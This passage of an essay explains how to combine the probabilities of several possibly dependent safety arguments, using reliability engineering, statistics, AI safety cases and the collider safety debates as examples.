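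In one situation we can calculate how much exaggeration is enough. Suppose the two failures would be independent if we knew the true failure rates, t1 and t2, but whatever makes one rate high may also make the other high. Since (t1 − t2)² is never negative, t1 × t2 is at most the average of t1² and t2². If both rates have mean m and the same variance, averaging over our uncertainty gives

P(both fail) ≤ m² + variance

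This formula, which Eckhardt and Lee found for programs that share the same hard inputs, is the worst case here. If each rate has a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 0.2%, the bound is five in a million. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a simpler rule that also works when the means and variances differ. The rule adds one standard deviation to each mean before multiplying, which in this example gives 0.3% × 0.3%, or nine in a million.

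### Doubts about the bounds themselves

So far we have treated the separate figures as certain, but a reader may doubt them too. As with a single report that may be flawed, the worst-case probability is roughly the bound plus the probability that the bound is wrong. If you are 99% confident that a safety system fails in at most one emergency in 1,000, the chance that it fails in the next emergency could be about 1.1%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derive this result and show that it demands high confidence. For example, you need 99.91% confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000 to get a firm bound of 1 in 1,000.

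When two bounds are both doubtful, the combined bound depends on what happens if one of them is wrong. Suppose a burglar must get through two locked doors. One locksmith reports that a burglar gets past the first door with probability at most 0.1%. Another reports that a burglar who is past the first door gets past the second with probability at most 0.1%. If both reports are right, the chance of a burglary is at most one in a million.

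Now suppose you are 99% confident in each report. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 1% + 1%, or 2%, whether or not the locksmiths' mistakes are connected. If you know nothing about what happens when a report is wrong, you have to allow for burglary being certain in those cases. The total risk is then at most 2% plus one in a million.

The risk can be that high only if a mistake in either report alone removes all the protection. For example, the first locksmith may have overlooked a window and the second a tunnel, and either would let the burglar avoid both doors. The risk is highest when the two mistakes never occur together, because the two 1% chances then add up to 2%.

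If a mistake means only that one lock is faulty, the other door still protects the house. The worst case is now the opposite one, in which both locks are faulty in the same 1% of cases, perhaps because they came from the same factory. The total is then about 1%, compared with about 1 in 48,000 if the two locks were never faulty together. Littlewood and Povyakalo prove a general version of this worst-case result, and find that the total is usually close to the smaller of the two doubts.

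Knowing how bad a faulty lock can be greatly lowers the worst-case total. If you are certain that even a faulty lock lets a burglar past at most 1% of the time, the total falls from about 1% to two in a million.

Adding doubts also works for a longer list of claims that must all be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system is safe to deploy. This part concludes that the developer could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take the system offline within a week. It has seven components, all of which must hold. With invented confidences of 60%, 80% and 90% in the three main claims, and some doubt about the other four components, the doubts add up to more than 100%, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. Multiplying the confidences instead gives about 20%.

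Adding the doubts and multiplying the confidences give almost the same answer when the doubts are small. For 95% confidence overall, each of seven components needs about 99.3% by either method. Adding doubts does not assume independence, contrary to what Barrett and colleagues write, because any overlap only makes the true total smaller. If seven failures are equally rare, the chance that at least one happens is between one and seven times the chance of a given failure, however they are connected. The chance that they all happen can be anywhere from zero to the chance of a given failure. Assuming independence is therefore much riskier for arguments that back each other up than for claims that must all hold.

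### Merging statistical evidence

Statisticians face the same problem when several tests of one hypothesis may be dependent, for example because they use the same data. They often report a p-value for each test, which is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as inconsistent with it as the one observed. If the hypothesis is true, a p-value of 5% or less should occur at most 5% of the time.

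Suppose the hypothesis is that a machine is dangerous, and five tests give p-values of 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 5%. Their average is 3%, but the average of several p-values is not a valid p-value. For example, suppose two tests are linked so that the second p-value is 10% minus the first whenever the first is below 10%, and equal to the first otherwise. Each p-value is valid by itself, but their average is 5% whenever the first is below 10%, so an average of 5% or less occurs 10% of the time.

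*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) discusses an older result that doubling the average of several p-values always gives a valid p-value, however the tests depend on each other, and that no smaller factor works in general. For five tests whose p-values average 3%, the merged p-value is 6%.

The other simple method is to multiply the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which here gives 5 × 2%, or 10%. This works because, if the hypothesis is true, each test has at most a 2% chance of producing a p-value of 2% or less, so the chance that at least one of the five does is at most 10%. This method is better when one result is much stronger than the rest. If the p-values were 0.1%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%, multiplying the smallest would give 0.5%, while doubling the average would give about 60%. Statisticians have to choose the method before seeing the results, because picking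 whichever gives the lower figure afterwards would make low figures too common.

If the tests are independent, a method that Ronald Fisher published in 1932 combines the original five p-values into one of about 0.01%. The method doesn't treat their product, about two in a hundred million, as the combined p-value, because multiplying p-values gives a small number even when none of them is small. Five p-values of 50%, for example, have a product of about 3%.

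E-values are easier to combine. An e-value is a measure of evidence against a hypothesis that is never negative and has a mean of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, describe it as the result of a bet. You stake £1 against the hypothesis, on terms that give you no expected profit if the hypothesis is true, and the e-value is the payout. A large payout is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

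In the earlier example, only one dangerous machine in ten passes the test. If the machine is dangerous, a bet that pays £10 for a pass and nothing for a failure has a mean payout of £1. A pass therefore gives an e-value of 10 against the hypothesis that the machine is dangerous.

Suppose the machine passes a second test of the same quality. If the tests are independent for dangerous machines, we can multiply the e-values to get 100. A dangerous machine then passes both tests one time in a hundred, so a payout of £100 for two passes still has a mean of £1.

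But the two tests may miss exactly the same dangerous machines. A dangerous machine then passes both one time in ten, and the mean payout is £10, which breaks the rule. If we don't know how the tests are related, we can average the e-values, which here gives 10. This is always valid because the mean of the average equals the average of the e-values' means, whatever the dependence. Vovk and Wang prove that no rule that treats all the e-values alike and holds under any dependence can give stronger evidence than the average.

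E-values can be multiplied without being fully independent, as long as they are sequential, meaning that if the hypothesis is true, each has a mean of at most 1 given the results before it. A second laboratory could meet this condition by designing a test that catches nine-tenths of the dangerous machines that passed the first laboratory's test. Two passes would then give a combined e-value of 100, even if the second laboratory based its test entirely on the first one's results.

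### Whether the caution is worth it

These bounds can seem too cautious to be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding up doubts as a general method for safety arguments, but they stopped because the guaranteed confidence in a large argument becomes very low and barely reflects how the argument is built. Bishop and colleagues similarly consider their worst-case formula too conservative for practical use when it rests on prior belief alone.

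Their formula becomes much more useful when there is a record of success. For someone with 99% confidence in a bound of 1 in 2,000, only 50 emergencies without a failure lower the worst-case figure from about 1 in 95 to about 1 in 1,700. The objection is therefore strongest for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because nobody can collect such a record. Reporting only the Fréchet limit also discards knowledge when there is good reason to think that two arguments are nearly independent.

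The limit is still useful because comparing it with the product shows how much of a low figure comes from assuming independence. For two arguments that each fail 0.1% of the time, the assumption lowers the figure by a factor of 1,000, and for three by a factor of a million. In the example with five p-values, the assumption accounts for most of the difference between 6% and 0.01%. Evidence that each argument is reliable can't justify these reductions, so anyone who claims them needs separate evidence about how the failures are related.

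The Fréchet limit can make a calculation less cautious. In another example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim about some software, and a separate analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They multiply this by 90% to allow for doubt about whether the two are independent enough, and get 89.5%, which is less than testing alone gives. But if only the independence is in doubt, the claim still has at least 95% confidence when independence fails. The combined confidence is then at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

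A reader can therefore start by checking whether the Fréchet limit is low enough for the decision. If a risk of 0.1% is acceptable, the reader doesn't need to argue about independence. Otherwise, the reader has to find out how often the second argument would fail when the first has failed.

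## Estimating partial dependence between arguments

Someone who doubts that two arguments are independent may still have a rough idea of how often the second would fail when the first has failed. Engineers have to make similar estimates when they install a backup, and they have several methods for doing so. The simplest requires one number besides the failure rates, and the most detailed one described here requires a dozen.

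### One number for the shared failures

Suppose a nuclear plant has two cooling pumps and needs only one of them. In the beta-factor method, engineers assume that a certain fraction of each pump's failures, which they call beta, come from causes that disable both pumps at once, such as a flood or a maintenance error. These are common-cause failures. The engineers treat the remaining failures as independent. If each pump fails with probability p, then

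P(both fail) = beta × p + ((1 − beta) × p)²

If p is 0.1% and beta is 5%, the first term is 1 in 20,000 and the second is just under one in a million. The total is about 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times the product of the two failure rates and a twentieth of the upper Fréchet bound.

The first term makes up nearly all of the total, so an error in beta matters as much as an error in p. Raising beta from 1% to 20% raises the chance that both pumps fail from about 1 in 91,000 to about 1 in 5,000.

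Engineers estimate beta from failure records or from checklists. If a pump has failed 100 times, and on five of those occasions its partner failed from the same cause, beta is about 5%. When there are few records, engineers can use the safety standard IEC 61508, which lists questions about a system's design and operation. They score the answers and convert the total into a value for beta.

Safety arguments have no failure record comparable to the one for pumps. Plants contain many similar pumps, and people notice when one stops. An argument about a new experiment is written once, and if it is unsound, nobody may ever find out, because the catastrophe may still not happen. Two arguments for the same claim are rarely both scrutinized enough for anyone to count how often such pairs fail together. Assessors could use a checklist to score whether two arguments use the same theory, data or software,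 but they would have no recorded failures with which to calibrate the score.

Using the 5% figure for pumps would therefore be a mistake. When one of the leading AI models that Hossain and colleagues tested was wrong, a second model was also wrong about 60% of the time. For two arguments, beta has to be a judgement of how likely it is that the same flaw would defeat the second argument if someone had just refuted the first.

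The method is also crude for three or more arguments, because it assumes that every common cause disables all of them. Adding a third pump would leave the result at 1 in 20,000. *Common Cause Failures* calls the beta factor the simplest of four methods. Another, the alpha-factor method, uses separate fractions for failures that disable exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. That would suit three arguments when only two share a premise, but someone has to supply the extra fractions.

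### A backup that may be perfect

The British nuclear plant Sizewell B has two systems that can shut down its reactor in an emergency. The main one runs on about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, and the requirement was that it fail in at most one emergency in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

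Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call such a backup "possibly perfect". A perfect backup is one whose design will never fail. They show that the chance of both systems failing in an emergency is at most the main system's failure rate times the chance that the backup is imperfect, provided we know both numbers.

To see why, we can assume the worst case, in which an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. Both systems then fail only if the main one fails and the backup is imperfect. But whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on which emergency occurs. Knowing that it has one therefore doesn't change the probability that the main system will fail this time, so we can multiply the probability that the main system fails by the probability that the backup is imperfect.

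For example, suppose one of 100 possible backups is faulty, and the main system fails in one of 1,000 emergencies. Only one of the 100,000 possible pairs of a backup and an emergency combines the faulty backup with the main system's failure.

We couldn't do this with the failure rates of two ordinary programs, which tend to fail in the same difficult emergencies.

In practice nobody knows the main system's failure rate or the backup's chance of being imperfect for certain, and the dependence returns because beliefs about one affect beliefs about the other. If the main system fails a test, assessors may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the task, and so trust the backup less too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the engineers understood the task. If they did, the main system fails in 1 emergency in 10,000 and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, the figures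 are 1 in 100 and 50%. The average failure rate is about 0.11% and the average chance of imperfection is 5.9%, which multiply to about 1 in 15,500. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives about 1 in 2,000, which is about eight times higher.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability, C, for any fault that the two systems might share. They assume that both systems fail if there is such a fault, which gives

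P(both fail) ≤ C + P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

They suggest a C of 1 in 100,000, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance of imperfection as plausible figures for a well-designed system. The bound is then 2 in 100,000. If engineers reduced the failure rate and the chance of imperfection to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be just above 1 in 100,000.

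Littlewood and Rushby think that assessors could defend a C as low as one in ten million, but they choose a larger figure to also allow for any remaining dependence in the assessors' beliefs. British assessors similarly refuse to accept any claimed failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, however good the evidence.

The bound is only as reliable as C. In the invented example, the doubt that affects both systems has a probability of 10%. A C of 1 in 100,000 would hardly allow for this doubt, so the bound would be about 1 in 13,500, well below the true figure. Setting C to 10% would be safe but far too pessimistic. A small C requires strong grounds for believing that the engineers understood the task.

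Littlewood and Rushby describe an incident in which a shared misunderstanding defeated a backup. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to take charge. Both had faults, and the one in charge could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the designers had set the aircraft's warning computer to ignore that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The fuel management and the backup alarm both failed because they relied on the same mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy.

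Another approach, which Littlewood and Rushby take from Littlewood and Povyakalo, does not use C. Assessors multiply the two bounds and add their doubts about them, as with the two locksmiths' reports, so 95% confidence in one bound and 90% in the other give at least 85% confidence in the product. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends this work to a "quasi-perfect" backup, whose failure rate is so low that it is practically perfect.

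The multiplication works because one number is a rate over many emergencies and the other is the chance of a permanent flaw. An argument that would rule out a catastrophe is like the backup because it is either sound or it isn't, so we can combine it in this way with a physical safeguard that fails once in 1,000 uses. But with two such arguments, both numbers are chances of a permanent flaw, and the flaws may not be independent even if we know both chances. The formula with C can still help if C covers the shared assumptions and there is good reason to think the remaining flaws are unrelated.

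### Two legs that share a specification

We can model the doubt that the arguments share, instead of setting aside a single figure for everything shared. Littlewood and Wright (2007) did this in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, for a claim that a piece of safety software fails in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies.

Two argument legs support the claim. In the testing leg, engineers run the software on thousands of simulated emergencies, and an "oracle" (whatever judges whether each response was right) reports no failures. In the verification leg, they prove mathematically that the software does what its specification requires. The oracle may be accepting wrong responses, and the specification may require the wrong behaviour. These doubts are related, because people who misunderstood the software's task could get both the oracle and the specification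 wrong.

Littlewood and Wright represent this as a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Their network has six variables:

- whether the specification is correct, which affects the oracle, the software's failure rate and the verification result
- whether the oracle is correct, which affects the test result
- the software's true failure rate, which affects both results
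- the verification result
- the test result
- whether the regulator accepts the claim, which depends on the two results

One approach to combining a verification argument with a testing argument is to assume the worst about a mistake in either. Any software passes verification if the specification is wrong, and no test ever shows a failure if the oracle is wrong. An expert then has to supply 12 numbers, such as the chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong.

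In one reasonably plausible case, the doubt that the software meets the target is about 12% with either leg alone and 4.5% with both, so adding the second leg cuts the doubt to little more than a third of its earlier value.

This case is favourable in one respect, because it gives only a 10% chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. The specification has a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle 50%, so if these were independent, the chance of both being wrong would be 17.5%. The paper's text describes the two doubts as positively associated, but the printed probabilities make the association negative. Putting 17.5% into the same formulas gives a doubt of about 7% with both legs, and 25% gives about 9%. In another of the paper's examples, the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and both are wrong 10% of the time. Testing alone leaves a doubt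 of 7.4%, and adding verification lowers it only to 6.2%.

The overlap between doubt about the specification and doubt about the oracle can matter more than anything else. Suppose that verification never passes faulty software when the specification is correct, and that the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The doubt left after both legs is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle is always wrong then. The oracle could be right 80% of the time overall in either case, so a reviewer who looked at each doubt separately couldn't tell the two cases apart.

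### A second leg that lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found an example in which each leg raises confidence by itself, but adding a successful verification to successful tests lowers it. The first column of figures in the table gives their calculated confidence that the software meets the target. The other columns apply their numbers to a million programs.

| Evidence | Confidence | Programs that pass | Of these, programs that miss the target |
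|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.01% | 1,000,000 | about 200,000 |
| Verification only | 96.59% | about 8,800 | about 300 |
| Testing only | 99.96% | about 782,000 | about 290 |
| Both | 96.71% | about 8,800 | about 290 |

The expert in this example believes that only about 1% of programs are free of faults. When the specification is correct, verification rejects almost all programs with faults, including hundreds of thousands that meet the target by a wide margin.

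Without any tests, verification is still useful because it also rejects nearly all of the 200,000 programs that miss the target. But testing removes all but about 290 of those, and the 290 have both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle, so they pass verification too. After testing, verification therefore removes nearly 99% of the good programs and almost none of the bad ones, which increases the share of bad programs among those left.

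Once a program has passed its tests, it has about a 1% chance of passing verification if it meets the target, and more than a 99% chance if it doesn't. Passing verification is therefore evidence against the claim that the program meets the target. A reader can check any second argument for this problem by asking how likely it would be to produce the same reassuring conclusion if the claim were false and the first argument had failed to detect this.

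This is consistent with the Fréchet bounds, under which two arguments can't both fail more often than the more reliable one does, because those bounds apply to failure probabilities that take account of everything the reader knows. Learning that the program passed verification raises the chance that the oracle is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%, which makes the testing leg less trustworthy than it was.

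Favorable evidence can lower confidence even in an argument with a single leg. In another example from Littlewood and Wright, an expert's confidence falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after the software passes 17,921 tests without a failure, because so many successes make the expert suspect that the oracle is missing failures.

Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs behind the reversal look unrealistic, including near certainty that the specification is correct, and they leave open whether real experts would ever hold them. They also looked for the opposite case, in which successful tests undermine a successful verification, and did not find one. Their results show that nobody can calculate the combined confidence from the two separate figures alone, but they don't show that second legs usually do harm.

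### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

Philosophers of science have found similar reversals while debating the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than repetitive evidence, other things being equal.

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) tested the thesis with a model in which an instrument either always reports the truth or gives random answers. In one example, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 20% of the time. Two positive reports from the same instrument raise the probability to 80%, but two from separate instruments raise it only to 77%. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports only 4% of the time, so the repeated result is evidence that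 the instrument is reliable.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to the assumption that unreliable sources answer at random. A biased source gives the same answer every time, so repeating its answer adds no support. With biased sources, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds when we compare fully independent sources with fully shared ones, but Claveau finds new exceptions for partly independent sources. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, disputes Claveau's measure of partial independence and argues that these exceptions do not threaten the thesis.

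*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, gives the example closest to Littlewood and Wright's. A source has a 75% chance of being reliable. An unreliable source has a one in three chance of always giving a positive report, and otherwise never gives one. Each of two effects occurs a third of the time if a hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. When the source reports the first effect, the probability of the hypothesis rises from 50% to 79%. When the same source also reports the second effect, the probability falls to 67%.

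The two effects would seldom both occur even if the hypothesis were true, but a source with a positive bias would always report both. So, as with the verified software, once the first report is positive, the second is more likely to be positive if the hypothesis is false (about 92%) than if it is true (about 50%).

This drop depends on the two reports sharing a source. Bovens and Hartmann prove that, in their model, a second positive report from an independent instrument always raises the probability of the hypothesis. So for someone reviewing safety arguments, finding a different team or method is more important than having the same people check another prediction.

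Researchers still disagree about how common exceptions to the variety of evidence thesis are. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. The model in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* also allows reliable instruments to make occasional random errors. In that model, the thesis still fails, but over a considerably smaller range of values, and it holds in most realistic cases. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, by Osimani and Landes, points out that the value of consistent results depends on how we think an unreliable source behaves.

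### Confidence in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Many researchers now want developers of advanced AI to produce them, which raises the question of how confident we should be when a safety case combines several arguments.

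Barrett and colleagues examined seven components that all had to hold, which made high overall confidence hard to reach. They suggest that several diverse arguments for the same claim might ease this problem, but they leave this for later work.

They also had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate how likely various objections to the safety case were to succeed. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73%, and repeating the process ten times changed them by only a few percentage points. The agreement between runs is little evidence that the estimates are right, because all ten runs share the errors of the process.

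*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for calculating confidence throughout a safety case. Each claim has a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to 1. For example, eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If a second source has the same results, an analyst who considers the sources independent adds the results together, and belief rises to 0.89. An analyst who considers them dependent averages the results, and belief stays at 0.8.

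Herd and colleagues call two sources independent if they rest on separate bodies of information, which they note differs from statistical independence. Littlewood and Wright's test results and mathematical proof would meet this definition, but one misunderstanding of the software's task can undermine both, so an analyst who added them together would be overconfident.

Herd and colleagues provide a way to avoid this. An analyst can attach an assumption to a claim, calculate the confidence in the claim supposing the assumption is true, and then allow for doubt about the assumption once. If two legs share an assumption, the analyst should attach it to the claim they both support, so that the doubt applies to both legs together.

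A second leg may also add little because its evidence is weak. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case for a company called RobotCorp. To build confidence, the case includes an argument from Google DeepMind that an AI system lacks the stealth and situational awareness it would need to cause certain harms. In an earlier assessment, the system's results on simplified tests gave only weak support for these claims. A system might fail a simplified test but still have the ability in real use. If a system with the ability is almost as likely to fail the test as one without it, the result should hardly change anyone's confidence, even if this leg is completely independent of the others.

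### Choosing how much to model

The right method depends on what the reader can justify. The table applies each method to a pair of arguments that each fail 0.1% of the time.

| What the reader can justify | Method | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only how often each argument fails | Upper Fréchet bound | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| That 5% of each argument's failures would also defeat the other | Beta factor | About 1 in 20,000 |
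| That all the shared assumptions together have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being false, and the other failures are independent | C plus the product | At most about 1 in 91,000 |
| How likely each piece of evidence is under every combination of true and false assumptions | Bayesian network | Depends on the numbers supplied |

Each of the last three rows gives a low figure only if the reader's extra information is correct, so they are not successively better answers to the same question. A network is worth building when the arguments rest on test results or other findings that could make us doubt a shared assumption, since the simpler methods can't show a reversal. But a network needs many inputs, and if these are guesses, the reader should try other plausible values, especially for the overlap between the doubts, and report the highest result.

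The second and third methods can also check each other. A C of 1 in 100,000 is 1% of each argument's failure rate, so it corresponds to a beta of 1%. Someone who proposes that C should therefore expect the second argument to hold in about 99 out of 100 cases where the first is wrong. Someone who would give it only an 80% chance of holding needs a C of about 1 in 5,000.

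## The safety arguments for particle colliders

Physicists have twice had to argue in public that a new machine would not destroy the Earth. The first was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State, which collides gold nuclei and was about to start when people raised the worry in 1999. The second was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which opened in 2008. Both times physicists gave several arguments for safety, some from theory and some from astronomy, and published enough of their reasoning for an outsider to list the premises.

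### Strangelets and the Moon

Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter, which nobody has ever observed, would also contain a third kind, and physicists call a small lump of it a strangelet. Kent lists five things that must all be true for RHIC to destroy the Earth in this way. Strange matter is stable, negatively charged strangelets can exist, and the collider can make them. A strangelet then survives being slowed down by the matter around it, and it fuses with one nucleus after another until it has consumed the planet. (The charge matters because nuclei are positive and would repel a positive strangelet.)

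Most physicists find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. But Kent adds that if the first three were true, the last two would be plausible, so the later factors do little to lower the overall probability.

Two groups also looked for astronomical evidence. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei that have been hitting other nuclei at very high speeds for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets often enough, we should see the damage.

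Busza and colleagues, who reviewed RHIC's safety for Brookhaven, based their argument on the Moon's survival for about 5 billion years. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and its surface is rich in iron. The table shows their bounds on the probability of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years, as Kent reports them. The lower energy is that of an older Brookhaven machine, which they thought slightly more likely to make strangelets.

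| Lunar collisions that count as similar to RHIC's | Bound at the lower energy | Bound at RHIC's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron | 2 in 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei hitting iron | 2 in a million | None |
| Gold-like nuclei hitting gold-like nuclei | None | None |

The bounds differ by a factor of 500,000 depending on which collisions count, and the closest match to RHIC gives no bound at all.

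The Moon argument also depends on an assumption about the strangelets' speed. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and anything they make keeps moving fast and may break up before it stops. Busza and colleagues assumed one formula for the strangelets' speeds and another for their chance of surviving. They thought only a bizarre distribution of speeds could remove the lunar bounds. Kent replies that an ordinary difference between iron and gold would be enough to remove them.

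### What the Moon's survival rules out

The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that nobody would find such a risk of destroying the Earth comfortable. Even the later upper bound of 1 in 100,000 allows up to 60,000 expected deaths among the 6 billion people then alive. Busza and colleagues withdrew the reassuring descriptions and relied on the theoretical arguments.

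In a note he added in 2015, Kent guesses that the confusion comes from how unlikely the Moon's survival would be if RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In that case, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be about e^−10,000. But the safety argument has to exclude a small risk at RHIC. A smaller risk means fewer expected strangelets on the Moon, and because that number is in the exponent, the Moon's chance of surviving rises very quickly as the risk falls.

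The next table applies this reasoning to the bound of 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime.

| Risk of catastrophe at RHIC | Expected dangerous strangelets on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | about 4 in 10^44 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
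| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 90% |

If the risk were as large as the stated bound, the Moon would still have had a more than one-in-three chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. By the rule of three, a 95% confidence bound is three times as large.

### Exploding stars and thirty steps

Dar and colleagues at CERN wanted a bound that did not depend on the strangelets' speeds when they formed. Cosmic rays also collide with each other in open space. Some of the strangelets made there would slow down in the thin hydrogen between the stars, and newly forming stars would sweep them up. Those stars would then explode as supernovas. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of supernovas to get a bound of 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years, and a bound of 2 in a million for a slow catastrophe taking up to a billion years.

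They concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But the bound on the probability of disaster was 2 in 100 million for each ten years of running, and over 50 million such periods the bounds add up to 1. As Kent points out, the bound is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point during such a run.

The supernova argument has its own premises. It assumes that strangelets moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light relative to the hydrogen survive the collisions that slow them, and then last until a star forms. Kent notes that strangelets with a lifetime between a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth, though almost none made in space would last long enough to reach a star. Strangelets might also become harmless after absorbing hydrogen but not after absorbing heavier nuclei.

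Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of failing, which is 150,000 times the bound the argument produces.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calls the supernova argument "independent" because it needs no assumption about how fast strangelets emerge. It does avoid that assumption, but it and the Moon argument both depend on how easily strangelets break up. If strangelets are more fragile than either group assumed, fewer survive on the Moon and fewer survive in space, though a slow one made at RHIC might still survive. Both bounds would then weaken together.

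Data from RHIC later reduced some of the doubt about the Moon argument. Ellis and colleagues report that RHIC also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and that the same model described the particles from copper and gold collisions. The speeds of known particles were also spread at least as widely as the Moon argument had assumed for strangelets. This evidence came too late for the decision to start RHIC, but it was available for the LHC. In the model, a collision produces particles at more than a trillion degrees, and a strangelet is very unlikely to form at that temperature. Ellis and colleagues therefore expected the LHC to make even fewer strangelets than RHIC, if it made any.

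### Adding theory to observation

Multiplying the chance that the theoretical arguments are wrong by an astronomical bound is unreliable because, as Kent warned, the two parts "are not independent". If that chance were 1 in 1,000, multiplying it by the supernova bound would give 2 in 100 billion, but only by treating the two as independent. Kent had heard versions of this argument in conversation but had never seen one in print.

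The product is valid only if the supernova bound still holds when the theory has failed. But if the theory has failed, physicists have been wrong about strange matter, and the supernova bound relies on their beliefs about how it behaves, such as the assumption that strangelets hold together about as well as ordinary nuclei. Suppose the bound then has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. The probability that the theory and the bound both fail is 1 in 10,000. If we know nothing about the risk after both have failed, we can't put the ceiling any lower than that, which is 5 million times the product.

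### Observers live on surviving planets

The survival arguments share another assumption, which nobody mentioned when RHIC started. According to Ord and colleagues, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed it out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years.

Suppose that under dangerous laws of nature, cosmic rays would destroy all but one planet in a thousand. Every observer would still find their own planet intact, whether the laws are safe or dangerous, because destroyed planets have no observers. On this reasoning, the likelihood ratio is 1, and our planet's survival is not evidence against dangerous laws. If we ignored this selection effect, our planet's survival would seem to make those laws a thousand times less likely.

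Because of this problem, the survival of the Earth and the Sun loses most of its value as evidence, and so does the Moon's if its destruction would have killed us too. The survival of distant stars is much better evidence, because we could be here to watch them explode. But it doesn't help with a third feared catastrophe, vacuum decay, in which a collision tips empty space into a lower-energy state and a bubble of the new state spreads at the speed of light. Nobody could see the bubble coming, so every observer would see an undamaged universe.

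Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect using the date of the Earth's formation. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues note that this figure depends on the correction, on a complex model of how fast planets form, and on the original Brookhaven analysis.

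### Three arguments about black holes

The main worry about the LHC was that it might make black holes. According to standard physics, gravity between particles is far too weak for that. But in some theories, space has extra dimensions too small for us to notice, and gravity could then be much stronger at very short distances. If one of these theories is right, the LHC might make microscopic black holes.

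*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* describes how the official reasons for not worrying have changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams calculated that the LHC might. A 2003 CERN report relied on the black holes evaporating, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned whether they would. CERN then commissioned new work, which led to a long analysis by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, containing three arguments in sequence.

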